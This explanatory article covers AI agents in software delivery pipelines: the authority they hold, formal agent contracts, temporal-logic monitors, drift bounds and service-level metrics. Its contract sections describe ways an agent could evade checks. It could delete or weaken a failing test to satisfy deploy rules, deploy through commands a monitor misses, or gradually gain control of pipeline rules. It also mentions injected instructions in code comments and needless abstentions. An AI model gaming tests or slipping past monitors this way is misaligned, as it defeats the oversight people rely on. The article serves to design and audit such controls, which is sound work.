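# Contracts, service levels and escalation rules for AI agents that test and deploy software

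## Agents in the delivery pipeline and the kinds of limit placed on them

A delivery pipeline is the chain of automated steps that builds, tests and releases software after someone submits a change. Engineers call it CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery (or deployment). For most of its history, the pipeline ran scripts and people made the decisions. A developer wrote the change, a colleague approved it, and an on-call engineer dealt with failures. AI agents now do parts of that work. An agent is a language model with tools that let it read the log of a failed build, edit files, run commands and look at the result before choosing its next step.

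Guillermo Rauch, who runs the hosting company Vercel, said in June 2026 that coding agents trigger more than half of the roughly six million deployments it serves each day, up from under 3% six months earlier. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) repeats the figure but warns that it includes previews, the temporary copies of a site that people look at before a change is released. Agents generate many previews, so the figure is much stronger evidence about who starts changes than about who alters live systems.

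A team that lets an agent into its pipeline needs to write down what the agent may do, in a document called an agent contract. How much the contract can achieve depends on where in the pipeline the agent works and what else limits the agent.

### One change, from submission to production

Take a small change, a correction to the way an online shop calculates shipping costs, and suppose that an agent wrote it.

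The agent submits the correction as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into the shared version. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a pull request normally starts workflows, the scripts that build and test the change. GitHub treats its own agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor and holds the workflows until a person approves them, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. This approval step also delays testing, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced in March that repository administrators could turn it off. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (2026) covers 61,837 workflow runs started by 3,067 agent pull requests, or about twenty runs each.

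The next stage is the build, which turns source code into a runnable program. When a build fails, an agent can try to repair it. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026), a paper on how much authority such agents hold, describes Nx Self-Healing CI, Datadog's Bits AI Dev Agent and a tool from the company Gitar as agents that watch the pipeline, write a fix and submit it through a pull request. In the late 2010s, a research bot called Repairnator was already monitoring failed builds and proposing patches for people to review.

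Agents in the test step now write tests as well as run them. In June, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), released a preview of a release management feature for its DevOps Agent. The agent reads the change, checks whether it could break other services, runs the software in an isolated environment and makes one of three recommendations: block, proceed with caution, or safe to release. AWS explains that the agent can also write a test plan for that particular change, whereas an ordinary pipeline runs the same tests every time. A newer AWS tool, Project C2, pairs language models with theorem provers, which are programs that check mathematical proofs. Wheatley (2026) reports in *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools* that if the tool fails to prove that some code behaves correctly, it writes a real test to confirm the bug and then suggests a fix to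 developers.

The merge then needs approval, which since September 2026 can come from software. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), approval by Copilot is off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, Copilot's approval counts toward the number a repository requires, just as a teammate's does. New commits cancel the approval, and administrators can restrict the feature to certain file paths.

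Staging is a trial run in a copy of the production system. The AWS agent can run its tests in such a copy if the customer provides one. The difficulty is usually getting realistic data. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports a preview feature that addresses this by giving an agent an isolated branch of the production database with the sensitive fields masked.

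The next step is a canary release, which sends the new version to a small share of traffic first so that the team can catch and reverse a fault before many customers notice. ENTER.CO's *AWS rediseña su plataforma para un usuario que no es humano* (2026) reports that the new version of AWS Amplify, a hosting service, gives agents a single interface for launching an application, reading its logs and reverting a change. Amplify's deployment settings include a gradual rollout. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* (2026) records that Eric Johnson, a developer advocate at AWS, showed this feature on stage at re:Invent, the company's annual conference.

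In production, agents act on running systems. Microsoft gives an example for its Azure SRE Agent (SRE is site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping services running). At 3:47 a.m., an alert reports high memory use. The agent finds memory use at 94% and no recent deployment, retrieves a note that a restart solved a similar incident, and proposes a restart. An engineer approves, and memory use falls to 42%. In autonomous mode, the agent would have restarted the service immediately and reported afterwards.

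### Service levels and error budgets

The decision to widen or reverse a canary release should depend on a number that people agreed on beforehand. The vocabulary for such numbers comes largely from *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering.

A service level indicator (SLI) is a defined measurement, such as the share of requests that succeed. A service level objective (SLO) is a target for that measurement over a period, such as 99.9% of requests over 30 days. A service level agreement (SLA) is a promise to users that attaches consequences to meeting or missing the objective, often a rebate or a penalty. To tell an SLO from an SLA, Google suggests asking what happens if the target is missed. If there is no explicit consequence, it is almost certainly an SLO. People often say "SLA" when they mean an SLO.

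The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective still allows. Thirty days contain 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes. A service that must be available 99.9% of the time may fail for the remaining 0.1%:

43,200 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes.

If the shipping correction takes the checkout page down for half an hour, 13.2 minutes of the error budget remain for the rest of the period. Google compares the failure so far with the budget and uses the gap to help decide when new releases go out, so a team in that position might well hold its next release. An error budget is a convenient way to limit an agent because ordinary software can compute the gap and stop a deployment without relying on a model's judgment. But the budget measures only the service, so an agent could restart the wrong machines all night without using any of it, as long as customers noticed nothing.

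### Why an agent is harder to bound than a script

A conventional pipeline runs a fixed set of steps in a fixed order, with explicit approval gates between them. Barnes and colleagues call this a deterministic execution graph. An engineer can read the file that defines the pipeline, list every action it will take, and grant permission for those actions only. The pipeline may still do harm, but a script that deletes the wrong table will do so on every run, so a rehearsal is likely to expose the mistake.

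Microsoft advertises its agent's ability to adapt to context. It says that scripts run the same action regardless of context, whereas the agent may respond to the same symptom with a restart on one occasion and extra capacity on another. This flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means that the agent's permissions have to cover every action it might need, including actions that would be wrong in a given situation. No one can check every combination of actions, either. With ten available commands, a five-step task has 100,000 possible sequences, and a successful run through one of them is limited evidence about the rest.

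Small error rates also add up over a long task. In a December 2026 keynote, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35%, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. (The calculation, 0.999 to the power of 1,000, gives 36.8%.) This assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. Real agents often notice a failed command and try something else, so the figure is probably too pessimistic as a forecast. Even so, a 99.9% success rate is not equivalent for an agent and a web service, because a failed web request affects only that request, while an agent may carry a mistake at one step through everything that follows.

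### Data-plane and control-plane authority

How far such a mistake can spread depends on what the agent can change. Barnes and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority. Data-plane authority is the power to act within one pipeline run, such as by rerunning a test or writing a patch. Control-plane authority is the power to change the pipeline's own rules, including its workflow definitions, deployment policies, approval gates and rollback thresholds. An agent that corrects the shipping calculation is working in the data plane. If it edits the workflow file so that a failing shipping test no longer blocks the merge, it is working in the control plane. Mistakes there can spread further, because a faulty rule can let through any number of bad releases, while a faulty patch damages only one.

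The difference is easy to miss because both edits may arrive as a few lines in a pull request. Most pipelines are defined in YAML, a plain-text configuration format, in files kept in the same repository as the code. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents and found that the agent had modified YAML files in 8,031 of them. Many YAML files have nothing to do with pipelines, so fewer than 8,031 changed the rules of delivery. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), agent pull requests that altered deployment infrastructure along with application code took 3.24 times as long to merge, a median of 13.13 extra hours. Reviewers might be more cautious with such changes, or the changes might be harder to get right.

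In May 2026 Barnes and colleagues reported that none of the publicly documented systems they examined gave an agent control-plane authority without human approval. They caution that they chose the systems to illustrate an argument, without conducting a systematic review, and relied partly on vendors' documentation, which may be incomplete or "marketing-influenced". Documentation also describes what a product offers, and customers may configure it quite differently. Barnes and colleagues also worry about drift, in which a team lets an agent write patches, then edit workflow definitions, and later adjust deployment thresholds. Each extension looks reasonable at the time, but together they can move control of releases from people to agents without anyone having decided that they should.

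Products released since May have weakened the finding, most plainly GitHub's approval feature. If an administrator turns it on, requires a single approval and leaves workflow files among the paths Copilot may approve, another agent's edit to the pipeline's rules could meet the approval requirement without any person reading it. This is an inference from the settings, not a use that GitHub recommends, and administrators can prevent it with the path restriction. The deployment company Akuity goes further in its marketing. Help Net Security's *Akuity gives AI agents operational context to safely ship software* (2026) describes how customers can ask an agent to create the whole delivery setup for a new service, including the rules for promoting a version from one environment to the next. The agent works under the permissions of the user who connected it, and a policy layer can block sensitive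 actions even if that user is allowed to take them. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) treats it as ordinary that an agent can modify pipeline configuration and push the change, sometimes without a person reviewing each step.

The products that Barnes and colleagues name are an illustrative sample, which leaves out at least one significant product, Azure SRE Agent. Microsoft's list of write commands for this agent includes one that creates role assignments, which give people or programs access rights. In autonomous mode, an agent whose own identity has permission to create role assignments could change what people and programs are allowed to do.

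So the May finding still describes GitHub's default settings well, but not what a customer can now set up. These products still involve human approval, but an administrator who used to approve a particular change to the pipeline can now approve a whole class of changes in advance. How much that approval limits the agent depends on how narrowly the administrator defines the class.

### Stated rules, enforced limits and approval gates

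A team can hold an agent to a limit in three ways.

A stated rule is a limit written in a prompt or a file, and it holds only if the agent follows it. According to AWS's *What's new*, customers of the AWS DevOps Agent have been able to write instructions in an AGENTS.md file since May 2026. The service inserts them into the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before any request. Stated rules take almost no effort to write, and they can express things that no permission system has a setting for, such as a preference for the smallest change that works.

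An enforced limit uses software or permissions outside the model to block a forbidden action, whether or not the agent cooperates. AWS, for example, has published guidance on narrowing an agent's permissions in the company's access-control system. If the agent's identity has no right to restart the payments database, the restart fails even if the model has concluded that it is needed. Microsoft's product rejects every delete command in this way. Enforced limits tend to be blunt, though. An Azure customer who grants the agent the Contributor role on a group of resources lets it manage everything in that group, so the permission allows foolish restarts as well as sensible ones.

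A human approval gate makes the agent wait for a person. It is partly an enforced limit, since software imposes the wait, but a person makes the judgement. In the review mode that Microsoft describes, the agent proposes an infrastructure change and an administrator approves or denies it. Emails, chat messages and queries to outside data sources go ahead without approval. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, yet incident response plans start in autonomous mode unless someone changes the setting. The gate also depends on careful review, and AWS acknowledges that reviewers under pressure approve changes without examining them thoroughly. paddo cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI, in which the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%.

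*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) presents AWS Greenlight, which went into preview on 1 December 2026, as a way to avoid the delay of having a person check each critical decision. Customers write rules in ordinary language, the service translates them into mathematical form, and automated reasoning checks the agent's actions against them. This turns stated rules into enforced limits. AWS says an agent cannot break a specified rule, but the proof applies only to the rule as translated. It cannot show that the translation matches what the team meant, or that the team thought of every rule it needed.

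An agent contract collects such limits in one versioned document with five parts: scope, prohibitions, budgets, metrics and escalation. Researchers have also proposed formal definitions. A team can apply any clause in any of the three ways, and the practical difficulty is that the wording may not show which one it chose. For example, "The agent must not deploy on Fridays" could be a line in a prompt, a setting in the scheduler that makes Friday deployments fail, or a note to the engineer who approves releases.

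## Formal contract proposals: what they specify and what they can prove

Researchers who write formal contracts for agents borrowed the word "contract" from two older ideas. Bertrand Meyer's Design by Contract, developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, attaches checkable conditions to ordinary code. A precondition must hold before the code runs, a postcondition must hold when it finishes, and an invariant must stay true throughout. A function that splits a bill might have the precondition that there is at least one customer and the postcondition that the shares add up to the bill. In the Contract Net Protocol of 1980, programs in a distributed system bid for tasks to decide which program does each one. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, keep the idea of a contract for a task but use it to limit how much an agent may consume while doing the task.

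The recent proposals are easiest to compare by applying them to the same agent. Suppose the online shop with the shipping correction has a second agent, which reviews pull requests. It reads each change, lists any problems and recommends whether to approve it.

### Limits on what the agent may consume

Ye and Tan define an Agent Contract as seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ), and illustrate some of them with a code-review agent. The inputs, outputs and budget figures below come from their example. The tools and time limit are added here to complete it.

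| Part | What it fixes | For the review agent |
|---|---|---|
| I, input | Format, validity checks and preparation | A repository name and a pull request number above zero, from which the system fetches the changed lines |
| O, output | Format and minimum quality | A summary, a list of issues and an approval decision, with at least 80% of issues correctly identified |
| S, skills | Tools and knowledge the agent may use | Reading files and running tests, but not merging |
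| R, resources | A separate budget for each resource | 100,000 tokens, 50 API calls, 10 rounds, $5 |
| T, time | Start time and longest duration | 15 minutes from activation |
| Φ, success criteria | Weighted conditions and a threshold | Explained below |
| Ψ, termination | Events that end the contract regardless of success | An exhausted budget, the time limit, a cancellation or an unrecoverable error |

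(Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers meter the use of a model.)

The success criteria work by addition. Each condition φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the agent succeeds when the weights of the conditions it has met reach a threshold θ:

Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

Suppose a contract gives a weight of 0.5 to covering every changed file, 0.3 to giving a line number for each issue, and 0.2 to checking for leaked passwords, with a success threshold θ of 0.8. An agent that skips only the password check still scores 0.8 and succeeds. If the weights add up to 1, a condition is compulsory only when its weight exceeds 1 − θ, which is 0.2 here. A team that wants the password check to be compulsory should therefore raise its weight above 0.2 or require it separately from the weighted sum.

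A contract starts as DRAFTED and becomes ACTIVE when someone activates it and the resources are available. It then ends as FULFILLED (the success criteria hold), VIOLATED (the agent has exhausted a budget), EXPIRED (time has run out) or TERMINATED (someone has cancelled it). Ye and Tan want every contract to end in exactly one of these states, so that the system can release unused resources and log an unambiguous result. But the conditions overlap slightly. The budget rule allows consumption up to and including the limit, yet a contract counts as VIOLATED as soon as consumption reaches the limit. A review that succeeds in the last of its ten allowed rounds is therefore both FULFILLED and VIOLATED, and whoever implements the framework has to choose one. The framework also has no state in which a contract waits for a person, and Ye and Tan leave contracts that specify human approval to future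 work.

The most useful rule in the framework concerns delegation. If the review agent hands parts of its work to other agents, their budgets together may not exceed its own:

Σ Rᵢ ≤ R_parent

Ye and Tan call this a conservation law, and it applies to each resource separately. They suggest holding back 10–15% of the total as a reserve and dividing the rest equally, by estimated difficulty or by negotiation. With 100,000 tokens and a 10% reserve, the review agent has 90,000 to give out. If it weights a security reviewer, a test reviewer and a style reviewer 3:2:1, they receive 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000. If the style reviewer finishes with only 9,000 used, the remaining 6,000 goes back into the pool, which now holds 16,000 including the reserve.

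Software can check these allocations before any agent starts, and no agent can change the result by arguing. Actual consumption is harder to control because the system gets a call's token count only after the call returns. Suppose the security reviewer has used 40,000 of its 45,000 tokens and starts a call that reads 20,000 and writes 4,000, bringing its total to 64,000. If the test reviewer also uses its full allowance, the total is 64,000 + 30,000 + 9,000 = 103,000, and the agents together exceed their budget although every allocation was correct. Ye and Tan acknowledge this gap. They report no violations of the conservation rule in their experiments, but one agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 tokens before the monitor stopped it.

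A team can reduce token overruns by refusing to start any call whose input plus maximum permitted output exceeds the remaining budget. Ye and Tan mention output caps as a way to approximate a cost ceiling. Their framework also puts the remaining budget in the agent's prompt, but it uses an external monitor to enforce limits by halting the agent between calls. The monitor can fully enforce limits on rounds, external calls and time, and it can stop a loop that has already used many tokens, but it cannot interrupt a single call that takes the agent over its token budget.

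### Limits on how the agent behaves

A review agent could stay within all of these budgets and still paste a password into a public comment. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, treats resource limits as a separate and complementary problem and concentrates on conduct. His contract has six parts:

C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R)

The preconditions (P) for the review agent might be that the changed lines have loaded and that the test results belong to the latest version. Invariants (I) are conditions on the agent's state at every step, and governance constraints (G) are conditions on every action. Both can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard condition breaks the contract. "No comment contains a password" is a hard invariant, and "never call the merge tool" is a hard governance constraint. "Every issue cites a line number" could be a soft invariant, which the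 agent may break for a while if it then recovers.

R is the recovery map. Given a broken soft constraint and the current state, it returns a short sequence of corrective actions, such as prompting the model again for a missing line number. If the map has no entry for a case, the monitor reports that recovery has failed and leaves the problem to a person or a supervising program.

The word "hard" describes how the definition counts a violation and does not mean that anything blocks the action. In Bhardwaj's experiments, the monitor logged hard violations without attempting to recover from them. When an agent breaks a soft constraint, his software by default only sends a notification, so nothing corrects the agent until the team deploying it writes the recovery code.

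Since language models do not behave identically every time, Bhardwaj defines compliance as a probability. Let C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) be the shares of hard and soft constraints that hold at step t. Provided that the preconditions hold at the start, an agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies its contract over a session of T steps if:

Pr[C_hard(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T] ≥ p

Pr[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ for some t′ from t to min(t + k, T)] ≥ p

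With p = 0.95, δ = 0.1, k = 3 and ten soft constraints, there must be at least a 95% chance that the agent gets through the whole review without breaking any hard constraint. There must also be at least a 95% chance that, whenever it breaks two or more soft constraints at once, it gets back to breaking one or none within three steps.

The soft condition allows both lasting and repeated violations. One soft constraint out of ten can stay broken for the entire session, because δ permits it. An agent could also break several soft constraints for three steps, comply for one and then start again. It would be out of compliance three-quarters of the time and still satisfy the soft condition, because k limits the length of each lapse but not the number of lapses.

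In Bhardwaj's example, an agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step has only a 36.6% chance of complying throughout 100 steps. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the chance that every violation gets repaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. Bhardwaj describes this as turning exponential decay into linear decay, but the decay is linear only in his approximation. If steps are independent, as he assumes, the exact probability over T steps is 0.9995 to the power of T, which still decays exponentially, though much more slowly. It is 95.1% at 100 steps and below 1% at 10,000 steps, so an agent that runs long enough will probably still leave a violation unrepaired.

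### The drift bound

Bhardwaj's main theorem concerns drift, the tendency of an agent to move away from its specification during a long session. His drift score D(t) runs from 0 to 1. It combines the weighted share of broken constraints with a measure of how far the agent's recent mix of actions has moved from a reference mix, recorded in sessions where the agent behaved well. He assumes that the score changes as follows:

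dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

The rate α increases drift. The recovery rate γ reduces it, and the reduction is larger when drift is higher. The last term is random noise of size σ, which averages zero.

The bound follows in a few lines. Averaging over many sessions removes the noise, so the mean drift m(t) obeys

dm/dt = α − γm.

Now write m as α/γ + e, where e is the distance from α/γ. Substituting gives de/dt = α − γ(α/γ + e) = −γe, so e shrinks exponentially, and

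m(t) = α/γ + (m(0) − α/γ) exp(−γt).

As time passes the second term vanishes, and the mean settles at D* = α/γ.

If the review agent drifts at α = 0.02 per step and recovers at γ = 0.2, then D* = 0.1. Starting from zero, average drift is about 0.063 after five steps and 0.086 after ten. Doubling the recovery rate would halve D* to 0.05.

D* is the average of a bell-shaped distribution rather than a strict bound, so in the long run the agent's drift is above it half the time. The theorem does limit the probability of larger excursions: Pr(D > D* + η) ≤ exp(−γη²/σ²). With σ = 0.03, drift exceeds 0.2 at most 11% of the time. Bhardwaj also states the condition γ > α, but this only guarantees that D* is below 1, which is already the maximum score. An agent with α = 0.02 and γ = 0.021 meets the condition, yet its D* is 0.95.

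The mathematics is standard. Physicists and statisticians know the equation as the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and nobody disputes its long-run mean. The open question is whether agents in a delivery pipeline drift in this way, and there are several reasons to doubt it:

- The rates α, γ and σ are constants in the equation. A provider may update the model halfway through a week of reviews, and the same model may drift faster as its context fills up.
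- Recovery grows in proportion to drift. Bhardwaj's experiments allowed one corrective prompt per turn, and if that can remove only so much drift, a fast enough α will outrun it and no equilibrium exists.
- The noise arrives in small, continuous movements. A malicious instruction hidden in a code comment could change the agent's behavior in a single step.
- The long-run result says little about a short session that starts badly, for example when the agent takes over a confused review from another agent.

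Bhardwaj's own data also fit the equation imperfectly. In his 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's average drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169, whereas the equation predicts that drift levels off.

Even if the equation held exactly, the theorem would not limit how bad a single action could be. The default weights in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) give broken constraints 60% of the drift score. If the review agent has 20 equally weighted constraints and merges a change it was forbidden to merge, that violation adds 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 to the score, which an operator watching for drift might not notice.

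### Combining two contracts

The original paper also proves under what conditions two contracts combine into one for a chain of agents. When a coding agent passes its patch to a review agent, the patch must be in a form the review agent accepts, and the coding agent's final state, together with the handoff, must establish the review agent's preconditions. If the coding agent carries out a recovery, the result must still meet those preconditions. This last requirement makes sense for a pipeline, because a late repair to the patch would make the test results out of date.

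The remaining condition requires that the reviewer's contract forbid nothing that the coding agent's contract allows. Teams usually separate the two roles so that the coding agent can edit files and the reviewer cannot, which violates this condition. The theorem therefore does not cover one of the most common reasons to have a reviewer. Because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, the chain may still work, but the team would need another argument to show it.

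Bhardwaj must also assume that, once the handoff is sound, the reviewer's success does not depend on what happened inside the coding agent in order to multiply the two agents' reliabilities. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption on two copies of one model, both copies failed in 90% of the cases where at least one failed.

### Keeping the contract separate from the machinery

Contracts also have to survive changes to the system around them. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, argues that most changes to an agent's behavior begin outside the team that owns it. A provider retires a model, for instance, or another department revises a policy. Song's contract is

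b = (C, I, A, V, G),

and the letters do not match those of the earlier frameworks. C is the context, which includes the caller's authority and the evidence the agent must have. I is the request that starts the work. A is the set of acceptable outcomes, V is the procedure for grading a run, and G is the operating envelope, with limits on time, tokens, tool calls and cost as well as absolute prohibitions.

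Two of these parts differ clearly from Meyer's. Preconditions become requirements for evidence, and each required item has a status at run time: resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. If the review agent needs a security scan and the scanner times out, the agent must withhold its conclusion or pass the decision to a person. It must not report that the scan found nothing. The postcondition becomes a set of acceptable outcomes, because two good reviews of the same change may have hardly a sentence in common.

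The grading procedure combines checks in ordinary code with judgments by a model, and it can return Pass, Fail or Indeterminate. Song counts an indeterminate result as a failure for safety rules, but for quality rules excludes it from the pass rate and reports it separately. This exclusion can determine whether an agent meets its target. If 90 reviews pass, 4 fail and 6 are indeterminate, the pass rate is 90/94, or 95.7%, which meets a 95% target. Counting the six as failures would lower the rate to 90%.

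Song's most practical idea is a convention for numbering and cross-references. Each rule has a permanent identifier. Suppose R03 forbids the review agent from approving changes to workflow files, and the team later decides to allow changes that affect only comments. It retires R03 and writes the new rule as R07, so an old log entry that cites R03 still refers to the rule that was in force at the time. Tests, permission settings and alerts cite the rules they support, but the contract never cites them. Engineers can therefore rename the approval tool or replace the model without editing the contract. The contract's version changes only when the required behavior changes. After replacing the model, engineers can rerun the tests against the same rules to see what the new model has broken.

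The contract doesn't mention how its rules are enforced, so readers can't tell from it whether R03 is enforced or only stated. Song's automatic check confirms that every rule has at least one test scenario and one evaluator, but a rule can pass with nothing in place to stop the agent from breaking it. A team could extend the check to require a matching permission or gateway setting for every prohibition.

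Song offers no proofs and says so. The method has a rule for permissions that resembles Ye and Tan's budget rule. An agent that receives delegated work may do only what both the delegating agent and the original caller may do. The control software works out that overlap, so an agent cannot gain permission just by claiming it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) applies a similar principle to each action. Its framework checks the action against the agent's delegated permissions, its owner's rules and the rules of the site it is acting on, then applies the most restrictive result.

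### Rules about order

Some of the most important rules in a pipeline concern the order of actions. Running tests and deploying may each be allowed, but deploying before the tests pass is a violation, and a check that looks at each call in isolation will miss it. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for describing when events happen relative to each other. Their system, ContrAgent, monitors the agent's tool calls.

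One of their examples allows a refund only after a policy check. If the team lets the review agent deploy the changes it approves, the same pattern gives

(¬deploy U tests_pass) ∨ G ¬deploy.

Here ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and G "always". The formula requires that the agent either does not deploy until a test run has passed or never deploys. The second option covers reviews that end without a deployment, which are allowed.

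ContrAgent treats the formula as a small state machine. In the initial state, it rejects any call to the deployment tool before the tool runs and shows the agent which rule applied and what to do instead. A passing test run moves the machine to a state that allows deployment. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same sequence of calls always gets the same result. The limit is enforced as long as the agent has no other way to deploy, such as a shell command that the monitor doesn't recognize.

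The formula as it stands has a hole. Once the tests have passed, the agent can edit the code and deploy the edited version. A second rule closes it:

G(edit → ((¬deploy U tests_pass) ∨ G ¬deploy))

Every edit reinstates the ban on deployment until the tests pass. A person reading "no deploy before tests pass" would probably assume this without noticing.

Each contract also separates an assumption about the environment from a guarantee by the agent. The assumption might be that the test service returns valid results. If that assumption fails, the monitor attributes the problem to the environment, which helps whoever investigates.

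A monitor is much better at preventing actions than at making them happen. For example, a rule might require the agent to check the service's health at some point after every deployment. An unfinished session can't violate this rule, because the agent might still run the check. ContrAgent reminds the agent of the pending check at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent does nothing, but by then the unchecked version is live. If the team instead required the health check to be the next action after deployment, ContrAgent would reject anything else the agent tried, but the agent could still stop without running the check.

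Xiao and colleagues also test whether a whole library of contracts can hold at once. This catches outright contradictions but can miss conflicts that arise only in particular circumstances. For example, one rule might require a rollback immediately after a failed health check, while another forbids any rollback before a manager approves it. A session in which no health check fails satisfies both rules, so the test finds no conflict. But if a check fails before a manager has approved a rollback, the agent cannot follow both.

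### What a proof leaves open

All these guarantees hold only for the rules as written. If the review agent deletes the failing test, runs the remaining tests successfully and deploys, it satisfies both formulas about deployment, but customers still pay the wrong shipping costs. If the team adds a rule against deleting tests, the agent might instead weaken an assertion inside one. Song acknowledges that passing every test cannot rule out a failure that the contract omitted.

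There is some evidence that omissions from a contract matter more than faulty checking, at least for rules about tool calls. ContrAgent caught 75.1% of the unsafe runs in one set of recordings. When Xiao and colleagues gave it perfect information about the most influential condition, the figure rose only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to violations that their contracts did not cover.

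Other conditions are difficult to measure. Ye and Tan's example requires the review agent to identify 80% of issues correctly, but computing that percentage requires a complete list of the issues, and a team that had one would not need the review. The team can estimate the figure on old pull requests with known bugs, which is useful but does not check the current review. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by keeping only the 37 policy rules that software could decide from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and leaving out rules that depended on facts in the database.

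Bhardwaj acknowledges the same limitation. His monitor can check that a field called "pii_detected" (for personally identifiable information) is false, but another program has to fill in that field. His benchmark supplies the values in advance, so the monitor's perfect score shows that it applies the rules consistently, not that a real detector would find the data. The review agent's rule about passwords has the same weakness. If 20 reviews in 1,000 leak a password and the scanner finds half of them, the monitor records 990 clean reviews, which meets a 99% target even though only 98% were clean.

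## Service levels for agents: metrics, sample sizes and chains of agents

The 99% target for clean reviews is a service level objective for what an agent did, whereas most objectives concern whether a service responded. A conventional service contract can specify availability, response times, throughput, error rates and recovery objectives. According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), a contract for an agent must also specify how much uncertainty to tolerate, how to measure validation coverage, how to divide the time budget between reasoning and tool calls, and what limits the cost when the agent can branch, retry and delegate. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a research manifesto, adds factual reliability and goal fidelity, which is how well the outcome satisfies the goal the agent received. A team must decide what counts as a good run before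 it can measure any of these.

### Sorting runs by outcome

Song puts every run into exactly one of five classes, starting with the most severe:

- A prohibited action, such as an unauthorized tool call or a leak of personal data.
- An incorrect conclusion, such as a diagnosis that the evidence does not support.
- An avoidable abstention, where the agent refused or escalated although it had the evidence and authority to act.
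- An appropriate abstention, where evidence was missing or stale, or the request was out of scope.
- A correct resolution.

A run that repairs the build but leaks a password therefore counts as a prohibited action.

Suppose the online shop's repair agent handles 1,000 failed builds in a month. It makes 820 correct repairs and 30 wrong ones, abstains appropriately 100 times and needlessly 49 times, and takes one prohibited action. Leaving out the appropriate abstentions, it could have repaired 900 builds. Its service levels might look like this:

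| Measure | This month | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes | 820 of 900, or 91.1% | Weak tests count bad repairs as good ones |
| Prohibited actions | 1 in 1,000 runs | The count includes only what a detector finds |
| Needless abstentions | 49 of 900, or 5.4% | The rate falls if the agent guesses more often |
| Human overrides | 25 of 850 proposed repairs, or 2.9% | The rate falls if reviewers stop reading |
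| Cost | $1,640, or $2.00 per correct repair | The cost per run, $1.64, hides the failed attempts |
| Time | 95% of correct repairs within 20 minutes | The figure omits builds the agent gave up on |

Song treats the rates of prohibited actions and avoidable abstentions as objectives with error budgets that can hold up a release. The budget for prohibited actions is zero. The limit on abstentions prevents an agent from meeting its safety target by escalating everything, and Song ties this limit to how many escalations the people receiving them can handle. At 20 minutes each, the 149 abstentions in this example would take them about 50 hours.

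Combining these measures into one score would defeat their purpose. In Song's constructed example, a new prompt cuts needless abstentions from ten to three in a suite of 200 cases, but the agent also approves three product reviews containing personal data. The overall pass rate still rises, from 91.0% to 95.5% based on the example's own rows, although Song gives the second figure as 93.5%. A release decision based on the overall pass rate would accept the new prompt, but Song's gate blocks it because the rule on personal data has its own threshold.

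The override rate is the hardest of the six to interpret because it depends on the reviewers as well as the agent. A team can separate the two effects by having a second person check a random sample of approved repairs. If that person rejects 10% of them while the official override rate is 3%, the reviewers are missing problems.

An agent's good results one month may also be a poor guide to its results the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical engineering: whether the system behaves the same way under identical conditions, whether it degrades gracefully when conditions change, whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail, and how severe its failures are. A more capable model is not automatically better on any of these, so a team that switches to one has to measure all four again.

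### Checking the outcome independently

Most of these figures depend on knowing whether a task succeeded, and the easiest source is the agent's own report. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) have a separate program judge success instead. Before the task starts, an operator sets a deadline and a condition that software can check. The program, which has read-only access, inspects the service until the deadline and returns one of three verdicts. "Fulfilled" means it saw the condition hold in time, "Violated" means it could read the service but did not see the condition hold in time, and "NotDetermined" means it could not read enough to decide. If the condition becomes true after the deadline, the original attempt still counts as a violation.

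The researchers tested the method on a live data service spread over several sites, using seven models. One task was to copy a file to another site within 30 seconds and confirm that it had arrived. Even without an injected fault, 23 of 56 attempts missed the deadline. Some models supplied a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call and its health indicators stayed green, but the file never moved.

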